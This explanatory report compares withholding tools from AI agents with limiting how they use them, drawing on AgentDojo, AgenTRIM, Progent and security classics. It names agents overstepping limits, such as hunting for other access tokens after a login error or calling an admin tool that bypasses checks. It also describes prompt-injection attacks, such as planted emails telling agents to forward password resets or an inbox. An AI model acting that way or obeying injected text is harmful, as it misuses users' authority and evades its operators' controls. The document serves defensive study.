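# Withholding Tools Versus Limiting How AI Agents Use Them

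## How an agent acts through tools, and what can go wrong

An AI agent is a program that runs a language model and a set of tools in a loop to reach a goal. This is roughly the definition given in *Agent Safety is a Box* by Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services who works on agent safety. A tool is a function that the model can ask other software to run, for example to search the web, send an email or make a payment. Every tool increases both what an agent can do for its user and what it can do wrong. The people who build agents can withhold a tool, which means leaving it out of what the agent can call, either permanently or for one task or step. Or they can grant the tool under usage control, which limits how the agent uses it, how much, with whom or with whose consent.

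This choice now affects ordinary consumers. On 2 December, OpenAI opened Dots, its assistants inside ChatGPT, to subscribers paying $20 a month. Dots can browse the web, send emails and make purchases through whatever accounts the user connects, Forlini (2026) reported that day in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. US subscribers at that price also got Wallet, a payment feature that completes a purchase once the user approves it, according to Ortiz (2026) in *Dots opens up*. Wallet combines both responses, since OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a design in which the agent can pay but never gets the card details.

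### The loop

Suppose a user tells a shopping agent to buy a replacement coffee-machine filter for under $40. The agent's software builds a prompt from the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and a description of every tool the agent may call. The model reads the prompt and writes a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with given arguments, such as `search_products("coffee filter")`. The software recognises the call, runs the function and adds the result, here a page of listings, to the text. The model then reads the longer text and writes its next call, and this repeats until it writes an answer with no call in it. Near the end, the model writes the call `pay(merchant, amount)`, and money moves only when the software runs it.

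So the model on its own changes nothing in the world. Most limits on tool use apply after the model proposes a call and before the software runs it.

The user's request and the seller's product page end up in the same text, and the model has to work out which parts are instructions and which are only information. Díaz, Kern and Olive (2025) write in *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* that current language models cannot rigorously separate the two, and that each further turn of the loop is another chance for the model to reason badly or for hostile text to take control of it.

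From here on, this report uses two examples. One is the shopping agent, which may need to pay. The other is an email agent that reads a private inbox with `read_inbox()` and may need to write to outsiders with `send_email(recipient, body)`. Anyone who knows the user's email address can send this agent text to read. A wrong purchase by the shopping agent costs money, some of which may come back, but a private message can't be taken back once a stranger has read it.

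### Four causes of harmful calls

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post about the company's coding agent, gives four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action.

The agent may understand the goal and try to help, but go beyond what the user asked and take a step the user would not have approved. In one case adapted from Anthropic's incident log, an agent hit a login error partway through a task and, instead of asking, began searching configuration files for other access tokens. Similarly, a shopping agent might find the filter out of stock and buy a new coffee machine that came with one.

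An agent may also make an honest mistake, such as taking a shared database for a test copy. Díaz and colleagues give an everyday example in which an agent told to "email Mike about the project update" picks the wrong Mike and sends him confidential material. The line between a mistake and overreach is not always clear. When a user told Anthropic's agent to "cancel my job", it chose the job with the closest matching name on a computing cluster and tried to delete it, though the job might have belonged to someone else. This was probably partly a mistake and partly overreach.

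In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content the agent reads, meant to turn it from the user's task to the attacker's, and the agent carries them out with the user's authority. A stranger's email might tell the email agent to forward the latest password-reset message. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a less obvious variant, in which a hotel listing contains text telling the model to always recommend that hotel. None of the agent's calls looks out of place, but the user gets bad advice and may act on it.

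The remaining cause is a model that pursues its own aims. Anthropic wrote that it was not seeing this in practice at the time, though it evaluates every model it releases for this behavior.

Anthropic notes that blocking the action is the right defence in all four cases, but the cause still matters because most limits miss some cases. A rule that stops nineteen mistakes in twenty removes most of the harm from mistakes, since they aren't deliberate attempts to get past the rule. An attacker will look for the cases the rule misses, and a capable model with its own aims might too.

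### Why the limit should sit outside the model

The easiest way to limit an agent is to write the limit into its prompt, such as "never spend more than $40." The model's output then depends on that sentence along with everything else in the same text, including the product pages. The instruction will often work, but it only makes a bad tool call less likely, and nobody can say in advance how much less likely when an attacker has written a page to cause one.

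The alternative is to put the rule in the software that runs the calls. If the model proposes `pay(merchant, 55)` and the limit is 40, the software refuses, and no wording on any web page can change how two numbers compare. Brooker argues that safety needs a layer of this sort, deterministic and outside the agent. Prompting and training help an agent succeed, on his account, but people build agents precisely because they are flexible, and it is hard to give strong guarantees about a flexible thing by trying to constrain what it thinks. His example is a shop's refund agent. Suppose software guarantees that no refund exceeds the purchase price and that each order gets at most one refund. Then the most a hijacked agent can give away is the total value of the orders, whatever the attack. The guarantee also requires that the agent have no other way out, so in Brooker's design the network blocks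 all traffic except through the gateway that checks the calls. (Amazon sells such a gateway, so he is not a disinterested party, but the argument doesn't depend on whose gateway it is.)

The sample policy he prints is weaker than this example. It lets one named user call the refund tool for any amount below $500 and doesn't limit the number of calls, so a hundred refunds of $499 would all pass. To cap the total, the software has to keep a record of what the agent has already done.

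Fixed rules also miss problems that a model would catch. The check on `pay` does not cover whether a $38 filter fits the machine. Díaz and colleagues argue that conventional restrictions lack the context that versatile agents need and can reduce usefulness too much, while a model's own judgment can still be manipulated. They conclude that neither is enough alone. A limit outside the agent can also use a model instead of a fixed rule. In Anthropic's auto mode, a second model evaluates the riskier calls.

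### Older ideas from computer security

Computer scientists met most of this long before language models. Saltzer (1973), in *The "Principle of Least Privilege" and Multics*, credits David J. Edwards of the US National Security Agency with the principle of least privilege, which is to give every program only the privilege it needs to get its job done. Two years later Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, set it among eight design principles. Several of its companions bear directly on agents:

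- *Fail-safe defaults*: refuse whatever nobody has expressly allowed.
- *Complete mediation*: check every access, including the hundredth.
- *Separation of privilege*: where possible, require two keys in different hands.
- *Economy of mechanism*: keep the protection simple enough to inspect.
- *Psychological acceptability*: make it easy enough to use that people apply it correctly as a matter of routine.

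The other two matter less here: that security should not depend on keeping the design secret, and that users should share as little machinery as possible.

Least privilege is harder to apply to a general assistant than to a payroll program. Over a year, the assistant may need nearly every tool its owner has, so even its minimum privileges are broad. Díaz and colleagues therefore apply the principle to the current task: an agent helping with creative writing should not be able to delete files during that task.

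An agent can use even well-chosen powers on behalf of the wrong person. Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* describes the classic case, which happened at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare's compiler kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the engineers gave it permission to write files there. The same directory held the billing file. Users of the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and Tymshare lost its billing information.

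Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, its licence and the user who ran it, and being unable to show which it was using for a given file. Having the compiler check for the billing file's name would have left other sensitive files exposed, and each restriction the engineers added to the system's rules broke some legitimate program. By Hardy's last count, the rule for opening a file needed fourteen "ands" and "ors". He prefers capabilities, which Saltzer and Schroeder describe as unforgeable tickets that prove their holder may use a particular object. The user would give the compiler a ticket for one output file, and the compiler could write its debugging output only there.

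An email agent under prompt injection is a confused deputy because it uses its owner's authority to read and send email to carry out the instructions of a stranger who has no such authority. If anything, it is in a worse position than the Tymshare compiler, because the stranger can supply a whole plan, while the compiler's user could supply only a file name. The closest equivalent to Hardy's remedy would be to give the agent permission to reply to one particular correspondent instead of a general permission to send.

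These ideas lack a good account of permissions that change with use. Classical access control treats a right as something a user holds and may exercise repeatedly until someone revokes it. Park and Sandhu (2004) wanted a more general theory in *The UCONABC Usage Control Model*, and the term "usage control" comes from this line of work. In their model, the system decides at the time of each request, based on authorizations, obligations and conditions. Authorizations depend on attributes of the user and of the thing requested. Obligations are acts that someone must perform before or during the use. Conditions are facts about the surroundings. The system can repeat its checks during the use and stop it midway, and the use itself can change the attributes.

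A budget is an authorization with a changing attribute. In Park and Sandhu's example of prepaid credit, a subject *s* may exercise a right *r* over an object *o* only if

credit(*s*) ≥ value(*o*, *r*),

and on allowing the request the system replaces credit(*s*) with credit(*s*) − value(*o*, *r*). Give the shopping agent $100 on these terms. A payment of $60 goes through and leaves $40, after which the system refuses one of $55, although it would have allowed the same payment an hour earlier. This is the memory that Brooker's sample policy lacks.

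A confirmation step, in which a person must approve an action before it runs, is an obligation. In Park and Sandhu's model, the person who must fulfill an obligation can be someone other than the one making the request. Their example is a child who needs a parent's agreement to join a web community. If the agent is in the child's place and the user is in the parent's, the rule is to allow a payment only if the user has approved that specific payment.

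A time limit is a condition, like their example of access during business hours. Permission to pay might expire at six on Friday evening, and if the system checks permission repeatedly, it could also end a session still running then. A cap on total minutes of use belongs with the budget instead, because use reduces the minutes left.

Park and Sandhu state their rules as necessary conditions, not sufficient ones, so an action may have to satisfy several at once. A payment, for example, may have to fit the budget, fall before Friday evening and have the user's approval. They don't cover how to enforce the rules, but they warn that attributes that change with use must be updated in a trusted way. If an agent could edit its own budget counter, the budget would not limit its spending.

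### Measuring usefulness and harm

To compare limits, researchers need to know what each one prevents and what its drawbacks are. Much of the evidence comes from AgentDojo, a test suite that Debenedetti and colleagues at ETH Zurich and the company Invariant Labs built in 2024. It simulates four settings, each with its own tools and data, such as an inbox, a calendar or a bank account. Each setting has a list of user tasks and a list of attacker goals, and each pairing of a task with a goal from the same setting is one security case.

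| Setting | Tools | User tasks | Attacker goals | Security cases | Example of an attacker goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 | Email a Facebook security code to the attacker |
| Slack | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 | Send a colleague a phishing link |
| Travel | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 | Book the most expensive hotel in Paris |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 | Send the attacker as much money as possible |
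| Total | 74 | 97 | 27 | 629 | |

In a banking case, the user might ask the agent to pay a bill stored in a text file. The test software puts the attacker's instructions somewhere the agent will read during the task, then runs the agent. Ordinary code then inspects the agent's output and compares the simulated bank before and after the run. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that fooled the agent might fool the judge too.

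They report three measures. *Benign utility* is the share of the 97 user tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks it. *Utility under attack* is the share of security cases in which the agent completes the user's task with no side effects from the attack. *Attack success rate* is the share of security cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. A case can count towards one of the last two measures or neither, but not both. Of 100 cases, an agent might complete the user's task cleanly in 60, carry out the attacker's goal in 15, and do neither in the other 25. A low attack success rate proves little by itself, because an agent with no tools would score zero and be close to useless.

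AgentDojo's scores from 2024 are out of date. They come from a time when the best models completed fewer than 66% of the tasks even without an attack, but the benchmark's design still affects how to read newer scores. AgentDojo tests for prompt injection, so its attack success rate doesn't measure overreach or honest mistakes. In its original form it gives the agent one task at a time, so it doesn't test an injection that tells the agent to wait for a later task with more useful tools. Scores also depend on the wording of the attack, and a defence that stops one fixed message may fail against an attacker who rewrites it. In many of the cases, the user's task only requires reading while the attacker's goal requires writing or sending. This favours defences that withhold tools, and a simple tool filter in the original paper cut the attack success rate to 7.5%.

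## Withholding whole tools

An agent cannot misuse a tool that it cannot call. Developers can withhold a tool permanently, for one task, or for one step. An email agent that never has `send_email` can read and summarise messages, but its user has to send the replies. Alternatively, software can provide `send_email` when the user asks for a reply and remove it when the user asks for a summary. Within a single task, it can withhold `send_email` while the agent reads the inbox and provide it once there is a draft to send.

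To remove a tool, the software must leave its description out of the prompt and refuse any call to it. Leaving out the description gives the model less reason to propose the tool, but the protection comes from the refusal, because an injected message can name a function that the prompt never listed. In *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, Iyer and Babu (2026) state that their design assumes the software will run only the tools the agent sees.

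### What withholding guarantees

Withholding a tool guarantees that the agent cannot call it, whatever leads the agent to try and however an attacker words a prompt injection. Iyer and Babu contrast this with guardrails, which judge an action once the agent has attempted it.

Withholding a tool guarantees that the agent can't use it, but the agent may still be able to get the same result with another tool. A shopping agent without `pay` can still spend money if it has a browser signed in to a shop that stores the user's card. An email agent without `send_email` can still send email if it has a command shell on a computer with a mail program. Even a tool for reading web pages can send information out, because the agent transmits the address of each page it requests, and that address can include a line from the inbox.

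In *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, Shavit (2026) sorted the 69 distinct tools in AgentDojo by hand. Of these, 44 only read the user's own data, 24 write something or act on the outside world, and one, `get_webpage`, reads from outside. He then replayed recorded attacks against a strict set of checks. When the checks covered `get_webpage`, 2.0% of attacks reached their harmful step. When he exempted that tool, 5.8% did.

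A developer who wants to prevent an outcome therefore has to withhold every tool that can produce it, and has to look at combinations as well as single tools. (The Rule of Two, which the section on filtered channels covers, is advice about which powers an agent should not hold together.)

### The AgentDojo tool filter

The tool filter that Debenedetti and colleagues included in AgentDojo withholds tools for one task at a time. Suppose the user asks the email agent to summarise the morning's messages. The software first shows the model this request and the full list of tools, and asks it to name only the tools relevant to the task. The model has not read any email yet, so no outsider could have influenced its choice. It names only `read_inbox`, and the software removes every other tool before the agent starts work. If one of the messages then tells the agent to forward the latest password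 reset, the agent may try to obey, but it has no tool for sending email.

Shavit describes a recorded AgentDojo run in which withholding a tool would have stopped an attack. The user asked who else was invited to a networking event and wanted their email addresses and a summary. The event's description contained an instruction to email an attacker, and the undefended agent sent the email. Shavit had a model list the necessary tools three separate times, using only the user's request. Each list included calendar and contact lookups but no way to send email, so it would have blocked the attack while allowing the two calls the user needed.

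In 2024, Debenedetti and colleagues ran the filter on GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models. With no defence, GPT-4o carried out the attacker's goal in 47.7% of the 629 security cases. The filter reduced this to 7.5%.

The remaining 7.5% probably came mostly from attacks that need only the tools the user's task needs. These make up 17% of the cases, and even a perfect choice of tools leaves them possible. If they succeeded as often as attacks did overall, they would succeed in about 0.17 × 47.7%, or 8%, of all cases, which is close to the measured rate. The filter probably stopped nearly all the attacks that a filter of this kind can stop, and few others.

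In November 2026, Shavit retabulated the filter's results from AgentDojo's published runs for the same model and attack. By his count, the attack success rate fell from 45.7% without the filter to 6.5% with it. Benign utility was 67.1% without the filter and 69.7% with it.

His 6.5% differs from the original 7.5% because he scored fewer tasks. He set aside every fifth task in each setting, 21 in total, to develop his own system, and scored the other 76. The one-point gap is well within the uncertainty, since his 95% interval for the filtered rate is 4.0% to 9.3%. The gain in benign utility, from 67.1% to 69.7%, is even less certain, because with one run per task it is a difference of two tasks, from 51 to 53 out of 76.

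### The argument that withholding is blunt

Withholding gives up every good use of a tool in order to prevent the bad ones. The argument that this is too blunt has four premises:

- The harm lies in a call's arguments and not in the tool.
- The tools a task needs are often enough for the attack too.
- Nobody can always know in advance which tools a task will need.
- Users who lose a function look for looser arrangements.

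If all four premises are true, removing tools makes agents much less useful, leaves many attacks possible and may push people towards something worse, so developers would do better to grant the tools and limit their use. Each premise is partly true.

**Whether a tool call is harmful depends on its arguments.** `pay(merchant, 38)` buys what the user asked for, while `pay(attacker, 3800)` steals from them. Withholding `pay` prevents both. *NOMOS* (2026), which presents a system for checking individual calls, also criticizes the tool filter for deciding per task rather than per call, which removes tools that the ordinary task needed.

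This is a good reason to prefer rules on arguments when someone can say in advance which arguments are right, but often nobody can. When Shavit had a model write a plan for each task, with limits on arguments wherever the user's request determined their values, 61% of the steps in the plans had no such limits. If a user says "reply to whoever wrote about the boiler", the agent has to get the address from the inbox, which anyone can send email to. If the task is only to summarise, no value of `recipient` is right, so withholding `send_email` does not hinder the task.

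**The tools a task needs are often enough for the attack.** Paying a bill, for example, requires a tool that could also send money to a thief. In AgentDojo, the task's tools are enough for the attack in 17% of cases, so the filter can fully block the attack in the other 83%, which is a lot for such a simple method. But these figures depend on the mix of tasks the benchmark's designers wrote, and they vary a great deal with the kind of work. *AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) reports a rerun in which the filter let through 1.6% of attacks in the workspace setting and 11.4% in banking. An agent that mainly answers letters or pays invoices would be exposed most of the time, while one that mainly reads would rarely have the tools an attack needs.

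Per-task withholding is also weaker when one conversation covers several tasks, because an injection can tell the agent to wait for a task that provides the tools the attack needs. Developers can prevent this by starting a new conversation for each task, but the agent then loses what the user said earlier.

**Nobody can always know in advance which tools a task will need.** If the user says "do what the plumber's email asks", the right tools depend on an email the agent has not opened. Less extreme cases seem to be common, judging by Shavit's figures. The model-written plans named an average of 4.1 tools out of the 11 to 28 available. They covered 91.5% of the calls the agent made in ordinary runs, but in at least 15% of the tasks the agent used a tool that the plan had left out.

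Part of this problem is easy to fix. Many of the missing tools were for looking things up, which does little harm if the agent can't send what it finds anywhere. When Shavit allowed every tool that reads the user's own data, the share of ordinary tasks blocked by the tool list fell from 16.2% to 8.8%, while the share of attacks that reached their harmful step stayed at 9.6%. An agent that knows from the start which tools it has may also find another way to get the same result.

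In the remaining case, the agent discovers after reading something that it needs to write or pay. If the software then grants the tool because of what the agent has read, whoever wrote the plumber's email can influence which tools the agent receives.

**Users who lose a function look for looser arrangements.** This premise has the least evidence behind it, though it is easy to imagine and is related to Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of psychological acceptability. A user whose email agent cannot send might copy its drafts across by hand, which is safe. The same user might instead give a general-purpose agent a command shell and the mail account's password, which is more dangerous than giving the email agent `send_email`. But any irritating limit can have this effect. As the section on confirmation describes, users who tire of confirmation prompts grant broad standing permissions to stop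 them. The premise is therefore a reason to make limits of every kind less irritating. How strongly it counts against withholding depends on how much usefulness people lose in practice.

### How much usefulness the filter costs

The published runs suggest that users lose nothing, and Shavit calls the filter's benign utility unchanged. Two reruns disagree.

| Evaluation | Ordinary runs | Benign utility without filter | Benign utility with filter | Attack success with filter |
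|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit, from published runs | 76 tasks, once each | 67.1% | 69.7% | 6.5% |
| Betser and colleagues | 97 tasks, five times each | 71.1% | 62.8% | 4.6% |
| *NOMOS* | 48 runs | 79.2% | 58.3% | 11.8% |

Betser and colleagues made the best of the three measurements of ordinary usefulness, because they used all four settings and repeated every run. Benign utility fell by about eight points overall, which is more than the variation between their runs. It fell by 11 points in the workspace setting and by nearly 15 in Slack, but rose by four in travel.

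The larger loss in *NOMOS* was probably measured only in AgentDojo's banking setting. The 48 ordinary runs covered 16 tasks three times each, and the 288 attacked runs covered 144 cases twice each, which exactly matches the size of that setting. The attack success rate of 11.8% is also close to the 11.4% that Betser and colleagues found there. If so, the 58.3% figure reflects the filter's effect on a banking agent, not on agents in general. Progent's developers, whose system of argument rules is described in the next section, also found that the filter reduces utility.

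The evaluations differ in ways that could change the results. Betser and colleagues used a later version of GPT-4o, against which attacks succeeded only 24.3% of the time without a defense. The filters also differ. In AgentDojo's original version, the model does the task in the same conversation in which it chose its tools. The evaluation in *ToolFence* (2026) starts the task in a new conversation that contains only the request and the shortened tool list. Nobody has shown how much of the disagreement such details explain. Still, three evaluations found a loss, and the one that found none ran each task only once, so the filter most likely reduces usefulness somewhat. A reasonable estimate of the loss is about eight points for tasks like AgentDojo's.

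Withholding has two advantages that these scores don't measure. One is that a person can easily check the result. A list of four tools takes a few seconds to read, and anyone who sees `send_money` on the list for "summarise my bank statement" will know something is wrong. Checking whether a set of conditions on recipients, amounts and dates does what its author meant takes longer and needs more skill.

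Withholding a whole tool also leaves no conditions to write wrongly. In an early version of Shavit's software, the model wrote limits on arguments as short pieces of code, but the software accepted only a small part of the programming language. That part had no way to go through a list, and many arguments are lists, such as a list of recipients. As a result, the software discarded roughly a quarter of the limits without warning. Shavit noticed and extended the language, but an operator who trusted those limits would have had fewer of them than it seemed. A tool list can be wrong too, but the error is a missing or extra name.

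All these attack figures come from older agents. Shavit also ran a small pilot with GPT-5.2, a newer OpenAI model, using the same attack and no defence. The injected text reached the agent in all 20 runs, but the agent never followed it. With only 20 runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 14%, and a fixed message from 2024 is an easy test for a newer model. But an operator today should not expect a filter to reduce attack success by forty percentage points, because the attack no longer succeeds that often without one. A filter still limits what the agent can do if someone writes a better attack.

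### Withholding step by step

Filtering once per task leaves a tool available for the whole task, even if the agent needs it for only one call. Betser and colleagues at Fujitsu Research built AgenTRIM to narrow that availability to one step.

Before anyone uses the agent, AgenTRIM's software finds its tools by reading the agent's code, then runs the agent to confirm that each tool exists and does what its description says. It labels a tool high-risk if it makes lasting changes to the outside world and low-risk if it only reads. During a task, each step then works as follows:

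1. The agent proposes its next calls.
2. If all of them are low-risk, the agent may use any low-risk tool. If all are high-risk, it may use only the ones it has just proposed. If the proposal mixes the two, it gets the low-risk tools, and the risky calls have to wait for a later step.
3. A second model, the judge, allows or blocks each high-risk call. It sees a short summary of the task's progress but none of the agent's reasoning.
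4. Another call to a model updates the summary from the user's request, the calls so far and their results.

When a user wants a bill paid, the agent can read files and transactions freely. When it proposes `send_money`, it loses access to every other tool for that step, and the judge compares the payment with the summary.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, the attack success rate fell from 24.3% to 2.3%, and benign utility rose from 71.1% to 77.1%. With Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, attack success fell from 49.2% to 4.3%, and utility rose from 70.1% to 72.2%. The protected agent took about 1.85 times as long and cost about twice as much to run.

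It is less clear how much of this comes from withholding. The software gives the agent whichever risky tool it proposes, so if an injection persuades the agent to propose `send_money`, only the judge can stop the payment. Betser and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time, and attack success rose in every case. Removing the summary also lowered utility sharply, which fits their explanation that undefended agents often get stuck calling the same tool repeatedly and that the summary helps break the loop. AgenTRIM is therefore partly a way to withhold tools and partly a form of automatic review, and its higher utility probably comes more from the summary than from finer filtering.

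AgenTRIM also has a gap that a cruder filter partly covers. The goal of one AgentDojo injection is only to make the agent visit a certain website. AgenTRIM labels `get_webpage` low-risk because it only reads, and makes it available at every reading step. The attack appears in all 21 Slack tasks and succeeded about half the time. Mostly because of this attack, AgenTRIM's attack success rate in the Slack setting was 12.7%, against 4% for the ordinary tool filter, which removes `get_webpage` when the task doesn't need it. An operator could relabel the tool as high-risk, but relabelling each reading tool this way reduces flexibility somewhat. When Betser and colleagues labelled all tools high-risk, utility dropped substantially.

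### Risk-aware causal gating

Iyer and Babu also choose the tools afresh at every step, but in their design the agent's own proposals play no part. They call it risk-aware causal gating. The developer writes a description of each tool that gives the facts it needs before it can run, the facts it produces, its risk level and any authorisations it requires. The software keeps a set *s* of the facts established so far. A medium-risk or high-risk tool *i* may appear only if

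*R*ᵢ ⊆ *s* and *α*ᵢ ⊆ *s*,

where *R*ᵢ is the set of facts the tool needs to run and *α*ᵢ is the set of its authorisations. For `send_email`, the authorisation is `recipient_confirmed`. Until that fact is in *s*, the tool stays hidden, even if the agent has finished a draft and sending it is the obvious next step.

The tool must also lie on the best route to the user's goal. The software gives each route a score, and the lowest score wins:

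score = number of steps + *λ* × total risk.

A route's score is its number of steps plus *λ* times its total risk, where *λ* is the weight the operator gives to risk. A low-risk tool adds 0 to the total risk, a medium-risk tool adds 1 and a high-risk tool adds 4. With *λ* = 2, a route with a single high-risk step scores 1 + 2 × 4 = 9. A route with three low-risk steps scores 3, so the software prefers the longer route. If the next tool on the chosen route needs an authorisation that is missing, the software shows the agent a tool that can obtain it, such as one that asks the user to confirm the recipient. If there is no such tool, the software shows nothing risky and asks for help.

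Iyer and Babu tested risk-aware gating on 80 tasks of their own, with three injections per task, or 240 attacks per model. They compared it with a simpler filter that shows only the tools needed next, regardless of risk. Under the simpler filter, all seven models made the attacker's high-risk call in 25% of the attacks. Under risk-aware gating, none did, and every model still completed all the tasks that required a risky action. The models used about 17% more text per task.

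These results confirm that the software works as intended, but they don't show how often real tasks contain risky shortcuts, or how well a developer could describe the tools of a real office in this way. The 25% is the same for every model because 20 of the 80 tasks contain a risky shortcut that the simpler filter exposes, and Iyer and Babu wrote those tasks. The zero follows from the design, since no model can call a tool that the software will not run. Iyer and Babu acknowledge that they have not yet tried an independent benchmark such as AgentDojo.

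Iyer and Babu's defence depends on who can add `recipient_confirmed` to the set of facts. They require that only trusted steps may do so, such as the user's own confirmation or a check of verified data, and never the text of a message. In their most useful experiment, they broke this rule and let injected text forge the authorisation. Attacks on a test program that obeys every injection then succeeded 25% of the time, as often as with the simpler filter. They argue that a security reviewer therefore only needs to ask which tools may set which authorisations, and a person can answer that from the tool descriptions without running the agent.

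Even with honest authorisations, the gate controls only whether a tool appears. Iyer and Babu say that their design does not prevent bad tool arguments or misuse after a legitimate authorisation. Once the software has accepted Dana as a confirmed recipient and shown `send_email`, the gate does not stop the agent from sending Dana's budget figures to someone else.

### When agents choose more power than they need

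Developers would not need to withhold a broad tool if agents chose a narrower one whenever it was enough. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested in June whether they do, using 544 simulated scenarios with no attacker. Each scenario offers six tools, three with ordinary powers and three with more than the task requires, and any one of the six can do the job alone. The ordinary tools return a temporary error, such as a lost connection, the first time the agent calls them, and work on the next try. The researchers counted how often an agent used a more powerful tool within five turns while it still had an untried ordinary one.

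Six of the eleven models did so in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had the highest rate, at 64.9%. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 were all below 10%.

Temporary errors made the problem much worse. GPT-5.2 went straight to a powerful tool in only 5 scenarios, but it used one in 13 more after trying one ordinary tool and in another 35 after trying two. In one scenario, a user asked an agent running on Qwen3-4B to enrol a student in a biology course. The ordinary enrolment tool returned an error saying that its service was briefly unreachable and that the agent should retry. Instead of retrying or trying its two other ordinary tools, the agent called `admin_force_entry_tool`, which enrolled the student and bypassed every check.

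This overreach also matters for the AgentDojo tool filter, which relies on a model to choose its own tools. Yang and colleagues didn't test such filters, but a model that tends to choose broad tools while it works may well choose them beforehand too.

The simplest of the three remedies tested was a prompt that told the agent to prefer the least powerful tool that would do the job and to retry at the same level before moving up. This lowered the rates, but it helped less once the ordinary tools began to fail, which is when agents escalate most.

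General safety training did not carry over to tool choice. The researchers took an existing method that trains agents to refuse harmful requests and applied it to two small models. On a benchmark of harmful tasks, Qwen2.5-7B's harm score fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, yet its use of needlessly powerful tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Ministral 8B's use of such tools fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%. Training an agent to refuse harmful requests does not teach it which tool to use for harmless ones, such as enrolling a student.

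Training aimed at the problem itself worked better. The models first imitated about 2,000 worked examples and then practised in simulated tasks. They earned a reward of 1 for finishing with ordinary tools alone and 0.3 for switching to a more powerful tool after trying all the ordinary ones, and lost 1 for switching too early. The share of scenarios in which Qwen3-8B used a needlessly powerful tool fell from 64.9% to 27.0%. The share fell to 18.9% for a version of Qwen3-4B that reasons at length before it acts, and to 39.7% for the standard version. Scores on general tests of knowledge, mathematics and tool choice barely changed. But ordinary tools failed once and then worked in both the practice tasks and the test, so the models may have learned that pattern more than a general habit of restraint.

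The study also gives reason to doubt Betser and colleagues' assumption that an agent with fewer tools never poses more risk than the same agent with more. Removing a tool doesn't increase the worst harm an agent could do, but it can make harm more likely, because an agent that loses a narrow tool and keeps a broad one may start using the broad one for everything. If the university's developers had withheld the ordinary enrolment tools and left `admin_force_entry_tool` in place, the agent would have bypassed the checks for every student. Developers who withhold tools should therefore start with the most powerful ones and make sure that the remaining narrow tools work reliably.

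## Rules on what a tool call may contain

An argument rule allows or forbids a tool call based on the values in it. A tool list can only specify whether an agent may call `send_money`, while an argument rule can allow payments only to the user's landlord, up to $900. The agent can still pay the rent, but the rule stops it from sending $900 to a thief or adding a zero and sending the landlord $9,000.

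Withholding a tool is a special case of argument rules, since the agent can't call a tool that no rule allows. In principle, then, argument rules can do everything a tool filter does and let through more of the calls the user wants. But the right argument values are often unknown at the start, as Shavit's model-written plans showed.

### How Progent checks a call

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe software that sits between an agent and its tools and checks every call against a policy. A policy is a list of rules. Each rule names one tool, either allows or forbids calls to it, and sets conditions on the arguments. A condition can compare numbers, look for a value in a list, check the length of a list or match a text pattern. A policy for paying rent might contain two rules:

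- allow `send_money` when `recipient` is the landlord's account and `amount` ≤ 900
- forbid `send_money` when `recipient` is on the bank's fraud list

When the agent proposes a call, the software checks that tool's forbid rules, then its allow rules, and applies the first rule that matches. If the landlord's account were on the fraud list, both rules would match, but the software would block the payment because it checks the forbid rule first. If no rule matches, the software blocks the call. No language model takes part in this check, so the same call under the same policy always gets the same result.

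A blocked call need not end the task. Each rule has a fallback, which can stop the agent, ask the user what to do or return a message. By default, Progent returns a message that gives the reason for the refusal, suggests trying other tools or arguments, and repeats the user's request. Repeating the request may help by itself. AgentDojo includes a defence that does this after every tool call. In one of Shi and colleagues' comparisons, that defence cut the attack success rate from 41.2% to 25.9%.

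An operator can also add standing rules that apply to every task, and a task's own policy cannot lift a ban set by those rules. In their AgentDojo tests, Shi and colleagues used standing rules only to allow harmless reading tools. They left everything else to a language model, which wrote a policy for each task.

### Changing the rules during a task

The model at first sees only the user's request, as with the tool filter. It can propose changes to the rules as the agent works, but by then it may be reading an attacker's text. Progent therefore treats changes that remove permissions differently from changes that add them.

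For a policy *P*, let

*A*(*P*) = { *c* : *P*(*c*) = *c* }

be the set of calls that *P* allows, meaning those that pass through the check unaltered. A change from *P* to *P*′ is a narrowing if

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*),

so that the old policy already allowed every call the new one allows. Any other change is an expansion. The software applies narrowings at once and holds expansions for approval. A change that drops ten permissions and adds one is still an expansion.

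Progent compares the two sets with a logic solver, a program that works out whether any values can make a formula true, because there are far too many possible calls to list. For each tool, the solver searches for arguments that *P*′ allows and *P* does not. If the payment limit falls from $40 to $30, no such arguments exist, and the change is a narrowing. If the limit rises from $40 to $50, a payment of $45 is one such case, and the change is an expansion. The model that proposed the change does not influence this classification, so between approvals the set of allowed calls can only shrink or stay the same.

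Shi and colleagues illustrate this with a user who asks an agent to carry out the actions in an email from alice@gmail.com with the subject "TODOs for the week".

1. The first policy allows only `search_emails`, with that sender and subject. The agent finds the email, which asks for a summary of the user's recent emails, posted to the user's Slack.
2. The model proposes allowing `read_emails` for the 20 latest messages, `get_slack_info` and `send_slack_msg`. This is an expansion, so it needs approval.
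3. The agent looks up the user's Slack handle, which is `alice`. The model proposes that Slack messages may go only to `alice`. This is a narrowing and takes effect at once.
4. The agent reads the 20 emails, and one contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to eve@evil.com. If the model ignores it, the policy stays the same. If the instruction fools the model, it proposes allowing `send_email`, which is an expansion that the approver can refuse.
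5. The agent follows the planted instruction and calls `send_email`. No rule allows the call, so the software blocks it and returns the fallback message. The agent then posts the summary to `alice`, as the user wanted.

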